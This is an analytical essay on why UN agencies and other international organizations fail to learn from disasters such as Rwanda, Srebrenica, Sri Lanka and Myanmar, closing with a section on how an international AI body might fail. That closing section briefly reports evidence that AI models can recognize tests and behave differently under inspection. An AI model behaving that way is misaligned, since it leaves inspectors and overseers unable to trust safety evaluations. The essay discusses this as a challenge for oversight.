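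Learning, in the sense of questioning an old theory and adopting a new professional consensus, can make things worse. The IMF's economists learned in this way when they turned against capital controls, and they later had to retreat from that position. An organization can also learn what to aim for without learning how to achieve it. Haas praised the World Bank only a year before the Bank reviewed its own failing projects.

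### Srebrenica and the Brahimi report

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, one of the six "safe areas", from a small battalion of Dutch peacekeepers and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Kofi Annan, who had run the peacekeeping department at the time, was Secretary-General when he published a report on the massacre in November 1999, a month before the Carlsson inquiry reported on Rwanda. He wrote that the UN had applied the rules of peacekeeping where there was no peace to keep, and criticized an "institutional ideology of impartiality" in the face of attempted genocide. He also blamed the Security Council, which had promised to protect the safe areas without sending enough troops. He mainly recommended that member states reflect on these problems.

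Annan then asked a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to propose reforms. In August 2000 the panel advised that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should presume they are allowed to stop it, within their means. It redefined impartiality as loyalty to the UN Charter and the mission's mandate, so that treating an aggressor and its victims alike could amount to complicity. It also said the Secretariat must tell the Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear".

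Much of this became policy. The Council had already begun authorizing missions to protect civilians, starting with Sierra Leone in 1999, and soon did so routinely. In its 2008 guidelines, the peacekeeping department told peacekeepers to be impartial towards the parties but not neutral in carrying out their mandate. This looks like learning, because the UN had dropped the belief that not intervening is always safest.

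Practice changed less. In 2014 the UN's internal oversight office examined 507 attacks on civilians that the Secretary-General had reported from missions with a mandate to protect civilians. The missions had responded immediately to only 101. Some of the other attacks may have been too far away for peacekeepers to reach, but the evaluators also found that missions almost never used force, even as a last resort.

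### Silence in Sri Lanka

The new doctrine was of little use in Sri Lanka, where the UN had no peacekeepers. The UN had a country team of development and relief agencies there, led by a resident coordinator, its senior official in most countries. In the last months of the civil war, which ended in May 2009, the army cornered the Tamil Tiger rebels and about 360,000 civilians in a shrinking part of the north.

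*With Courage and Coherence* (Kurtz, 2015) describes the UN's response. When the UN withdrew from the rebels' capital in September 2008, it did not disclose that the government had repeatedly bombed the area around its base. That December, John Campbell of the World Food Programme told the BBC that conditions in rebel territory resembled those he had seen in Somalia. The government banned him from the north, and the UN did not renew his contract. In January 2009, two workers with a trapped aid convoy saw the army shell medical facilities, although the army had the facilities' coordinates.

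The country team began to count deaths, including only those that three independent sources had confirmed. It showed diplomats the figures but left out that the army had caused most of the deaths. When the UN's human rights chief, Navi Pillay, published the figures, the resident coordinator, on instructions from headquarters, apologized to the government and said the figures were unreliable.

Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led an internal review of the UN's actions in Sri Lanka, which the UN published in November 2012. According to the passages in Sri Lanka Brief's *UN Internal Review*, senior staff saw keeping quiet about violations as the only way to get more aid through. Petrie called this an "institutional culture of trade-offs" and thought the UN could have delivered aid and condemned the killing at the same time. Whether or not he was right, the evidence increasingly contradicted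 the staff's assumption that silence would get more aid through. Kurtz points out that nobody could call silence effective after the UN had lost its base and the army had shelled the area around the convoy.

The review also blamed the UN's structure and its members. The resident coordinator's post was too junior for the job, and few senior staff had experience of armed conflict or human rights. The Security Council hesitated even to put Sri Lanka on its agenda. Kurtz adds that European states had supplied the government with arms, the United States had trained its forces, and India and the United States had provided intelligence. These governments might not have acted even on a franker briefing.

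Petrie also found that headquarters had been guided by what it thought member states "wanted to hear" instead of what they "needed to know". The Brahimi panel had warned against this in almost the same words 12 years earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2012) lists other lessons from Rwanda that, according to the review, the UN had forgotten, such as having staff on the ground who understood human rights and getting their information into discussions at headquarters.

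### Human Rights up Front and Myanmar

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon responded to the review in September 2013 by adopting *Human Rights up Front*, a plan of more than 60 measures. Under the plan, officials from the political, development, relief and human rights offices would meet every quarter to discuss countries at risk, and a group of agency heads would agree on early action. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns on UN affairs, reports that 16,000 staff took an online course. The United Nations' *'Human Rights Up Front' Initiative* urged staff to show "moral courage" and pledged that headquarters would support those who showed it.

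Kurtz judged the initiative's start promising. People who attended the quarterly meetings told him that the UN's responses had become more coherent, and the political department was raising more crises informally with the Security Council. But agencies still competed with each other, and the training covered human rights norms but not how to negotiate over them, which senior staff also needed to know. Many of his interviewees were running the initiative, so the praise is less convincing than the complaints.

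Myanmar was a hard test of whether the UN had learned from failure. The army's expulsion of the Rohingya in 2017 followed years of warning signs. Gert Rosenthal, a Guatemalan diplomat, reviewed the UN's conduct and reported in 2019. According to the Universal Rights Group, a research organization, he found that UN officials had split between those who favoured "quiet diplomacy" and those who wanted "robust public advocacy". The resident coordinator restrained the more outspoken offices. UN press releases avoided the word "Rohingya", which Myanmar's government refused to use. Headquarters received mixed messages about how serious the situation was.

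Like Petrie, Rosenthal thought that the UN could have combined both approaches, and he wanted it to agree on a common strategy. He blamed the structure of the system rather than any particular individual or agency. Sixteen organizations then wrote to the Secretary-General about his report and recalled an earlier appeal for an inquiry that would ensure accountability (Human Rights Watch 2019).

The advocates of quiet diplomacy had some reason for caution. Petrie had been resident coordinator in Myanmar until 2007, when the government expelled him because his office had criticized it during pro-democracy protests. Any successor would almost certainly have known that public criticism could lead to expulsion.

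UNA-UK argued that Human Rights up Front had failed in Myanmar because the UN had not changed its structure to match. Resident coordinators still answered to the UN Development Programme, which needs good relations with governments to do its work. Since 2019 they have reported to the Secretary-General, a reform that was already under way at the time of Rosenthal's report. The change removes one reason for coordinators to stay silent but does not protect them from expulsion.

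Inquiries into UN failures from Rwanda to Myanmar repeatedly found that officials received reports of terrible violence but passed on accounts that were weaker or more confused than what the UN as a whole knew. In Rwanda and Srebrenica they were protecting the impartiality of a peacekeeping force, and in Sri Lanka and Myanmar they were protecting access for aid and development work. The peacekeeping department may therefore have learned something that the rest of the UN had not. The inquiries can't settle this because the UN only holds them after disasters, so they leave out any cases where officials learned from earlier failures and prevented another.

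### Missions that learned

Lise Morjé Howard avoided this problem in *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (2008) by comparing successes with failures. She studied ten completed missions and judged six successful, including those in Namibia, Mozambique and East Timor. The failures were in Somalia, Rwanda, Angola and Bosnia. Missions succeeded when the warring parties consented, the Security Council's interest was moderate rather than intense, and staff learned on the spot. By learning she meant gathering information, coordinating their work and adjusting it to the people around them. In Namibia, for example, the mission opened about 40 offices across the country before the 1989 election, so its staff could hear about intimidation and explain the vote to people directly.

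Howard found much less learning from one mission to the next than within a single mission. This difference helps explain how an organization could succeed in Mozambique and fail in Rwanda in the same year. It is harder to show that learning caused the successes, because a mission with willing parties and a supportive Security Council has far more room to adjust. In Rwanda, Dallaire noticed what was wrong and proposed a response, but headquarters would not let him try it.

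In *The New World of UN Peace Operations* (2011), Thorsten Benner, Stephan Mergenthaler and Philipp Rotmann studied learning across missions by following a dozen attempts to change how the UN handled policing, courts, the return of fighters to civilian life, and the coordination of its own agencies. They counted an attempt as learning only if staff used knowledge to question the organization's rules and then changed them. This required someone to collect the knowledge, someone to argue for a new rule, and managers to adopt it. The results were mixed, and a good idea could fail at any of these steps.

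The UN's peacekeeping department set up a lessons-learned unit in 1995. After the Brahimi report, the unit grew into a section that collected reports from departing staff and placed "best practices" officers in missions. This made it easier to find out what had gone wrong in other missions, but a unit that collects lessons usually has no authority to make a busy commander follow them.

In 1994, peacekeepers in Kigali drove away from a school full of people who had sought their protection. The clearest sign of progress came from South Sudan. When fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, on 15 December 2013, civilians ran to the UN's bases and the mission let them in. Tens of thousands entered within days, and at the peak the bases sheltered more than 200,000 people.

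The Universal Rights Group notes that some people credit Human Rights up Front with the decision to open the bases, which saved thousands of lives. I doubt that the plan was the main cause, because Ban had adopted it only three months earlier and the UN launched it publicly in the same month as the fighting. The mission's commanders had a mandate to protect civilians, and a crowd had gathered at the gate. The longer-term change in doctrine since Rwanda probably mattered more than the new initiative.

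Opening the gates also gave the UN a task it had not prepared for. The bases became crowded camps, often divided by ethnic group, that peacekeepers had to defend for years. In April 2014 armed men broke into the base at Bor and killed about 50 people. In February 2016 attackers, some of them in army uniform, killed at least 30 in the camp at Malakal. UN investigators found confusion there about the rules for using force, and some peacekeepers had abandoned their posts. The mission had learned to let civilians in, but some of its soldiers still did not act as if they were responsible for fighting to protect them.

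### Why lessons fade

An organization that investigates itself has a reputation to protect. The New York Times' *Leaked Report on Sri Lanka Critical of U.N* (2012) quoted a draft summary of Petrie's review, which described "a sustained and institutionalized reluctance" to stand up for civilians and referred to "many senior U.N. staff". The published text has "a continued reluctance" and "some senior staff". Because this compares a draft summary with the body of the final report, it does not prove that anyone softened a particular sentence. The published version was still harsh, and its annexes described how named officials had played down the casualty figures.

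Human Rights Watch's UN director, Philippe Bolopion, said that the UN could not blame "the system" without saying who was responsible for it. Naming those responsible is fair to the victims, but it may conflict with learning, since officials who expect punishment have less reason to tell an inquiry what they knew.

Staff turnover also hinders learning. People on short contracts take their experience with them when they leave, and those who want another contract hesitate to criticize the last operation. In *Policy Dysfunction in Humanitarian Organizations*, Walkup (1997) found relief organizations extraordinarily rigid despite a constant supply of newcomers, who should bring fresh ideas. He traces this rigidity to the distress of the work.

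Aid workers arrive hoping to help and find that they can't do nearly enough. Walkup describes four ways of coping, which people may combine or skip:

1. **Overwork.** They work up to 20 hours a day and let colleagues and refugees decide less, because consulting them takes time.
2. **Detachment.** They spend more time on paperwork or with other expatriates. A Kenyan working in the Rwandan refugee camps at Goma said, "You have to put on blinders and act like a machine."
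3. **Transference.** They blame donors, superiors or the host government for failures, and eventually the refugees themselves.
4. **Distortion of reality.** They persuade themselves that the programme is succeeding, or that people need less than they first thought.

These private defences become part of the culture when enough people share them. Offices adopt report forms with little space for bad news, and middle managers filter out complaints that would require action they can't take. Jargon is another defence. Staff called hoes and seeds "self-sufficiency packages", although these couldn't make a family self-sufficient after a drought. Newcomers feel the same distress as their predecessors and find these defences already in place.

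The organization then defends its claims of success against outsiders. Walkup says that managers often chose researchers who had written favourable reports before, and suppressed unfavourable ones. After several donors paid for a large evaluation of the relief effort for Rwandans, a World Food Programme official told him that "UN agencies were furious" and had demanded a rewrite.

Walkup built this model from interviews and his own observation. He did not measure how common each stage was or compare relief agencies with less stressful workplaces. The model also explains some failures better than others. In Rwanda and the Rohingya operation of 1994, headquarters overruled the staff closest to the suffering. If distress were the main cause of denial, one would expect more denial in the field than at headquarters.

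Walkup's point about money applies to headquarters as well. Relief agencies depend on their donors' approval, and refugees seldom get to tell donors what they think. Consultants to UNHCR reported in 1991 that no other organization they worked for had so few ways of finding out whether the people it served were satisfied. Donors could change this by paying for training, keeping experienced staff and accepting honest reports of failure, as Walkup recommends, but they generally preferred their money to go straight to victims.

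### Do member states reward learning?

Governments have supported some lessons and blocked others. After the Brahimi report, they paid for many more staff in the peacekeeping department but refused to create the unit the panel wanted for analysing information about conflicts, because many feared that the UN would gather intelligence on its own members. The Carlsson inquiry had named the lack of such analysis as one of the failings in Rwanda.

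Human Rights up Front met similar resistance. Russia, China and many developing countries worried that stronger states might use it as a pretext for intervention, a reasonable fear given earlier interventions. In 2018, according to the Universal Rights Group, China and Russia used the General Assembly's budget committee to block money for the post that oversaw the initiative. Its supporters did little to stop them. Louis Charbonneau of Human Rights Watch told the South China Morning Post that many countries that traditionally back human rights "mainly pay lip service" to them.

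The Secretariat had also neglected the initiative. António Guterres, who succeeded Ban in 2017, focused on a broader agenda of preventing crises and rarely mentioned it. Damplo and Saad spent nearly a year on a report about what was left of the initiative, because the Secretariat had given so little clear information. Some officials told the Universal Rights Group that the work continued quietly under another name. They may have been protecting it from governments that disliked it, but staff elsewhere could hardly follow a policy they didn't know still existed.

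The UN can lose troops when it holds people responsible for failure. After fighting in Juba in July 2016, in which peacekeepers failed to protect civilians and aid workers, Ban commissioned an inquiry and then dismissed the force commander, a Kenyan general. Kenya called this unfair and withdrew its soldiers, about 1,000 of them. Some of its anger was understandable, since the general had been in the post for only a few weeks. But the next Secretary-General who considers dismissing a commander will remember how Kenya reacted.

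In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a reform meant to keep the UN "effective, cost-efficient and responsive", as the human rights group ISHR quotes it. It included a review of the thousands of tasks that member states have given the organization. Presenting the results that August, he said the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports the previous year and that one in five got fewer than 1,000 downloads. Most were routine papers rather than inquiries into failure, so producing fewer might leave staff more time for the few that matter.

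The job cuts are a greater danger to the UN's institutional memory. A manager who must choose between funding a relief convoy and keeping an evaluator will usually choose the convoy. The UN may not notice what it has lost until the next crisis, when staff need someone who remembers why the last plan failed. Producing fewer reports would help only if the useful ones were kept, and many of those exist because member states asked for them. Governments also have a say in whether the Secretariat writes an honest report that would embarrass them.

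## Whether bureaucratic culture or member states are to blame

Inquiries into the UN's failures have usually blamed both the staff and the member states. That may be fair, but the remedy depends on how much each contributed. Retraining officials would not have saved a mission that failed because governments sent too few troops, while more money might only have funded the same mistakes if officials had misread the situation.

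### The case against the staff

To show that a failure was a pathology in Barnett and Finnemore's sense, a critic has to establish four premises:

1. The staff had discretion, so they could have acted differently.
2. They used that discretion in a way that damaged the mission.
3. Their organization's rules and beliefs explain their choice.
4. Other staff with different rules and beliefs, under the same pressure from governments, would have chosen differently.

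The first premise is easy to get wrong because an organization's staff may have less freedom than its written rules suggest. Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) gives the example of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes policies and drafts the budget, and governments decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and governments almost always decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. A critic who had read only the constitution might therefore blame the director-general for programmes that governments wrote.

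But a determined leader can sometimes do more than this suggests. Salomons, who joined the FAO in 1970, recalls that its head, Addeke Boerma, confronted member states about the causes of famine, and they still elected him to a second term. A critic therefore has to show that officials had a choice in each decision. In Rwanda, UN officials could not supply troops themselves, but they could have told the Security Council about the January cable, since Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General alert the Council to any threat to international peace.

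The main problem with the second premise is hindsight. A choice that ended badly may still have been the best one available, as UNHCR's pragmatists said of the Rohingya returns. Lall also points out that officials usually have reasons to want their organization to succeed. Even those who care only about a bigger budget can get one more easily if governments think the organization does good work. This is a good argument against suspecting officials of selfishness, but it does little to weaken Barnett and Finnemore's theory, in which officials do harm while trying to serve the mission.

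Establishing the third premise requires knowing officials' motives. Officials may follow a rule because they believe in it, because it protects them from criticism, or because they expect governments to punish them for breaking it. Interviews held after a disaster, like Barnett's on Rwanda, are poor evidence of which motive officials had.

To support the fourth premise, a critic has to find someone else who faced the same pressure. Roméo Dallaire wanted to raid the arms caches in Kigali and his superiors in New York did not, but only they had to answer to the Security Council, so culture may not explain the difference. UNHCR's record in Bangladesh offers a closer comparison. In December 1992 the agency withdrew in protest at forced returns, and in 1994 it gave way to the same government over the same group of refugees. It clearly had some choice, but its culture can hardly have changed completely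 in two years, so culture alone does not explain both decisions.

### States as principals, staff as agents

*Principal-agent theory* comes from economics and is about people who hire others to do what they cannot easily do or check themselves. A patient (the principal), for example, relies on a doctor (the agent) who knows more about medicine and may have different interests. The agent can do less work than promised (shirking) or steer the work towards their own preferences (slippage). Watching the agent costs money, and no contract covers every situation, so a sensible principal accepts some of both.

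Principal-agent theory treats an international organization's member states as principals and its staff as their agent. The member states of a vaccine agency, for example, could station an auditor in every district to stop waste, but they would do better to accept the waste if the auditors cost more than the vaccine they saved.

Principal-agent theory does not specify what the agent wants, so researchers have to bring in a separate theory, as Ege (2020) notes in *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want*. Some economists assumed that officials want bigger budgets and more power. Barnett and Finnemore objected that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had opposed the expansion of their own organizations. They also thought the comparison with doctors was misleading, because a doctor would be in business without any particular patient, whereas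 states create a secretariat and write its mission. It is therefore unclear where a secretariat's separate interests would come from. They argued that staff acquire many of their goals from their professions and from working in the organization.

Ege reviewed 39 journal articles published between 2015 and 2019 and found that researchers mostly portrayed international officials as responsible and less self-centred than economic theories suggest. This is evidence about what researchers believe, which may not match how officials behave.

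If the staff are mostly conscientious, the member states are the obvious place to look for the cause of failure. An international organization can have nearly 200 of them, and they often disagree. They may give it conflicting orders, as the Security Council did over the Bosnian safe areas, or approve a task and then withhold the money for it. They may also make their opposition so obvious that staff stop proposing things. On this account, officials can fail even when they are well informed and committed to the mission.

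### The request that nobody makes

The absence of a request in the files does not show whether an official never thought of asking or did not ask because refusal was certain.

Suppose the head of the vaccine agency could ask governments to suspend the rule that every district must have a complete register of children. She values success at 100 points and expects to lose 5 points of goodwill by asking. If she puts the chance of approval at 2 percent, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, which is less than she would lose, so she doesn't ask. Her deputy doesn't ask either, but his reason is that he thinks vaccination without a register is bad practice. With either reason, the rule stays in place and the children get measles.

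If governments became more sympathetic and the chance of approval rose to 30 percent, the expected benefit of asking would be 30 points, and the head of the agency would make the request, though her deputy still would not. But the head would ask only if she noticed the change. If she stopped checking years ago and now tells every newcomer that governments would never agree, her old estimate has become one of the agency's beliefs.

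One way researchers can separate the two explanations is to look for information that staff withheld from governments. Governments cannot have vetoed a response to a warning they never received, so officials who withheld it are responsible for at least that failure. Even this evidence is ambiguous if governments had made clear that they did not want bad news, as Charles Petrie's review suggested in the case of Sri Lanka. The case against the staff is strongest when governments were asking for the information.

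If two offices answer to the same member states but only one adapts its work to local people, as some did in Burundi, the member states are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparisons can also count against culture, as when the same IMF unit judged the Irish and British property booms very differently.

Researchers can also see what staff do after the pressure on them changes. Staff who were only waiting for permission should change course faster than those who believed in the old approach. But a major failure often changes what governments want and what staff believe at the same time, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did.

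### Does independence help or harm?

If staff left to themselves tend to go wrong, organizations with more independence from governments should perform worse. Lall tested this in 2017 on 53 organizations. Leaving out the seven that were public-private partnerships or non-governmental bodies did not materially change the results.

He measured performance with ratings from the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The British and Australian assessments, which were the most detailed, covered results, costs, financial management, openness and strategy. To measure independence, he asked the head of each organization whether its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the governing body's agenda, and how that body made decisions. He also used financial accounts to calculate how much money came from sources other than governments. Separately, he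 scored how much independence the written rules gave each organization.

Organizations with more independence in practice received better performance ratings. The relationship was positive in all six models and statistically significant in five. Independence on paper had no clear relationship with performance, and it was a poor guide to independence in practice (the correlation was only 0.35).

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extended the study to 54 institutions and added ratings from a network of donor governments. A one-standard-deviation increase in practical independence went with a rise from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in formal independence went with a rise to only the 52nd.

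He attributes this to a change in governments' incentives. When they found an organization, they want to solve a common problem. Later, each is tempted to use the organization for its own purposes, while the staff remain more attached to the original goal. He compares the FAO with the World Food Programme, which is also based in Rome and works on hunger. In the 2023 ratings, the World Food Programme came 11th and the FAO 44th. During the Cold War, the World Food Programme's staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite American opposition. At the FAO, food-exporting countries had blocked staff proposals for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. However, the two organizations do different work, and donors may rate the World Food Programme more highly because food deliveries produce visible results sooner than advice on farming.

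Donors may have rated organizations highly for doing what donors like. But the five governments broadly agreed with each other, and their ratings tended to match surveys that included people in developing countries. Good performance may also lead governments to leave an organization alone. Lall used a statistical method designed to separate the two directions of influence and found signs of both, with independence affecting performance more than the reverse. The method assumes that the features he used to predict independence, such as how hard an organization's tasks are to monitor, affect performance only through independence. In the 2017 article, he acknowledged that he could not verify this kind of assumption.

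Lall's results are the best available evidence against the idea that independent staff are usually the problem. He reads Barnett and Finnemore as implying that more autonomous organizations perform worse, and he criticizes the three case studies in *Rules for the World* because they vary little in autonomy or performance. But a weaker version of the pathology thesis could still be true, in which independence helps on average but some independent organizations develop harmful habits. Lall could not test this because he did not measure bureaucratic culture, which he considered too hard to measure objectively.

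His rankings also do little to settle the individual cases. The sample did not include UN peacekeeping or the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNHCR came 22nd of 54, and the World Bank came first. The Bank's rank is some evidence against the view that its approval culture routinely defeats its mission, but the ratings date from long after the Wapenhans review and only compare the Bank with other organizations.

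Lall also found that organizations with stronger systems for independent evaluation, complaints and public access to information received better ratings, which fits the theory of insulation rather well. An organization free of close government control can apparently still benefit from outsiders who tell it when something is wrong.

### Organizations as scapegoats

Governments sometimes blame an international organization for a decision they made or wanted themselves. In the 1980s the economist Roland Vaubel argued that governments give organizations "dirty work" that would be unpopular at home. The political scientist James Vreeland developed a similar argument in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), which found that some governments sign IMF agreements because they want the conditions as well as the loan. Uruguay signed one in 1990 although it had ample foreign reserves. Its government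 was struggling to get economic reforms past domestic opponents, and the agreement made rejecting the reforms more costly.

Somalia is a more direct example. Many politicians in Washington blamed the UN when American soldiers died after the Mogadishu raid, even though the soldiers had been under American command. Kofi Annan used to joke that SG, short for Secretary-General, stood for "scapegoat".

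A government's accusation is therefore weak evidence that the staff were at fault. It may still be true, since a scapegoat can also be at fault. International officials shift blame too, as UNHCR did in its press release about the Tanzanian deadline. Letters and cables written before a failure are more useful than either side's later statements, because the people writing them did not yet know what they would have to explain.

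Scapegoating is also hard to reconcile with the view that international organizations are mere tools of governments. A finance minister can shift blame to the IMF only if voters believe that its staff make real decisions. Governments may exaggerate the staff's independence, but voters would soon stop believing the excuse if the staff had none.

### Verdicts on four cases

The table applies the three kinds of evidence to the best-documented cases.

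| Case | Did staff withhold information? | Did other offices act differently? | What happened when pressure changed? | Verdict and confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rohingya returns, 1994 | Headquarters claimed that 95% wanted to go, despite warnings from the field | Field staff objected to mass registration | UNHCR gained access after foreign criticism, then gave way to new threats | Mainly governments, with help from UNHCR's repatriation culture. Moderate |
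| Rwanda, 1994 | The Council did not hear about the January cable | The commander wanted to act, but under different pressures | The Secretary-General asked for force in April, and governments sent few troops | Culture contributed to the silence (moderate). Governments caused the shortage of troops (high) |
| World Bank lending, around 1990 | Appraisals left out likely problems | No good comparison | Promotion rules changed, but directors still wanted loans | Shared, with rewards probably mattering more than beliefs. Moderate |
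| Inspections in Iraq before 1991 | No sign of it, and governments held back intelligence | No good comparison | The agency soon requested a special inspection in North Korea | Governments set the limits, and culture hardened them. Moderate |

Blame for Rwanda has to be judged separately for the handling of information and the lack of troops, because different people controlled each. Governments' failure to send soldiers in May supports blaming member states for the lack of troops, but it is weaker evidence about why Annan's department did not raise the matter with the Council in January. The verdict on that silence would change if a document showed that important Council members had privately told the department not to raise it.

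The third test has never really taken place at the World Bank. Lewis Preston changed the formal rewards for staff, but the directors and borrowers who wanted more loans stayed much the same. If managers kept valuing loan approvals, they may simply have been responding to the directors.

Nuclear inspectors became more assertive soon after their Board supported them, which suggests that some had been waiting for permission. But by then they had also learned that a state could build a second, secret programme, and this would have changed their minds whatever the Board wanted. Minutes from the 1980s could settle the question if they showed that staff had proposed a special inspection in Iraq and governments had discouraged it.

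### Pressure that becomes habit

Many failures may begin with governments and continue because of the staff, a possibility Barnett and Finnemore allow for. In *Knowledge, Practice, and Power*, Bueger and Heßelmann report a compatible view of method from a 2010 workshop, where researchers thought that explanations based on rational interests were a useful starting point but seldom complete.

Bureaucratic habits could begin as responses to member states' objections. If governments objected to a practice, staff would stop it, write procedures that leave it out, and train newcomers to follow them. The newcomers would never hear about the objection, so they would learn the procedure as the right way to work. If governments later changed their minds, nobody in the office would think to propose anything different.

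Nuclear safeguards fit this account fairly well, since even the agency's lawyers came to believe in a ban that was not in the inspection agreement. But governments were still resisting broader inspections in 1979, so it is hard to say that the habit persisted after the pressure ended.

An explanation that blames both pressure from member states and bureaucratic habit has to show when the pressure eased and that staff carried on regardless. Without that evidence, it can fit almost any failure, because a critic could attribute whatever governments did to pressure and everything else to habit.

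The clearest example of a habit outliving its political support is UNHCR's rule that refugees should return home only voluntarily, and that habit was a good one. Western governments had much less reason to back the rule after the Cold War, but in 1996 UNHCR staff defended it against the proposal for "imposed return", and it stayed in the handbook. The agency broke the rule in Tanzania the same year, so its culture gave refugees little protection against a determined government. But the rule gave refugees and their supporters something to appeal to, and a reform that made staff more responsive to member states could have removed the rule.

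The mixed explanation also affects how to assign blame. In Bangladesh, UNHCR might have kept its individual interviews if the government had not threatened to end their agreement. The government might have found mass returns much harder to arrange if UNHCR had refused to replace the interviews with registration. If both are true, either side could have prevented much of the harm, and dividing the blame into percentages would understate what each could have done.

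## Which failures an international AI body would be prone to

Governments and researchers have proposed three kinds of international body for artificial intelligence (AI). A *scientific panel* reviews research and reports to governments. An *inspectorate* checks whether companies and states follow agreed rules. A *joint laboratory* builds frontier AI (the most capable current models) for several states. As of December 2026, only a scientific panel exists, and its members first met in March. Predictions about how such bodies would fail are therefore mostly inferences from older organizations that did other work.

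### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). They review existing research on civilian AI and write an annual summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, and the next report is due for a meeting of governments in May 2027. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support for the Panel from existing UN resources.

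On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. WAICO is outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

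A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. WAICO would admit any state, without a test of shared values, and put development first. The planners had chosen a name, a city and a purpose, but had not yet specified a budget or voting rules. WAICO may grow into one of the three kinds of body, but so far it is mainly a promise to cooperate.

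Nine countries and the European Union also belong to a network of national AI institutes, founded in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The members share methods but cannot inspect anyone, and they remain national bodies. The American institute, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

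People have proposed an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but neither exists. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private firms, and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

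### Vague aims, rare disasters and few experts

Barnett and Finnemore expected a vague mission, weak feedback and a dominant profession to make bureaucratic pathologies worse. The table applies these conditions to each kind of AI body. The entries are inferences, except for the facts about the UN Panel.

| | How clear is the mission? | How soon would staff learn that they had failed? | How wide is the pool of experts? |
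| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scientific panel** | Fairly clear, since it summarizes research | Soon for factual errors, late or never for misjudged risks | Fairly wide, because many fields study AI |
| **Inspectorate** | Vague until members define "safe" | Soon for small faults, rarely for the risk of disaster | Narrow, because few people outside the companies know frontier models well |
| **Joint laboratory** | Divided between building powerful AI and restraining it | Soon if a model is weak, rarely if it is dangerous | Narrowest, because few people have trained such models |

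Safety is a much vaguer goal than that of nuclear inspectors, who look for missing material and have an agreed figure for how much makes a bomb. If a test shows that an AI model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 2% to 5%, scientists can check those numbers, but somebody has to decide whether the increase is acceptable. At present, companies decide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verified them.

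Disasters would be too rare for an inspectorate to learn much from them. If it cleared 20 models a year, and one in 200 could cause a catastrophe, it would work for ten years on average before it cleared a dangerous one. Its staff could easily spend that decade believing that their methods worked. They would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors never had, because a model may react to being inspected. The Panel described evidence that models can recognize a test and may then behave differently, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

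### How alike are AI safety experts?

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in 2024, is the most direct study of the profession's shared assumptions. They argued that people worried about advanced AI had formed a close community around a few ideas, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Members met on the same web forums, used the same career services, entered the same prize competitions and relied on similar forecasts. They then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they could appear to be independent voices.

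If this is right, an inspectorate that hired mainly from this community would adopt its priorities, much as the IMF adopted a view of markets from the economists it hired. Staff might spend most of their effort on the risk of human extinction and little on harms such as chatbots that encourage suicidal users.

A defender of the community can fairly reply that people who have studied the same evidence will often agree, and that some of the community's early warnings have held up. Its members worried that models might behave well only when tested, long before experiments showed this behaviour. An inspectorate without them might have designed its tests on the assumption that models don't detect when they are being tested. Members also disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is and whether companies should stop building larger models, though they may still share a view of which questions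 matter.

The larger concentration of expertise is in industry, where private firms produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that industry also pays for much AI research, which favours commercial applications over the study of effects on society. An AI body could therefore be narrow in two ways. Staff from the companies might find the risks familiar and manageable, while staff from the safety community might take odd results as signs of catastrophe. Hiring from both would lead to some useful arguments, but the body would still have few people who know how a hospital or a customs office works.

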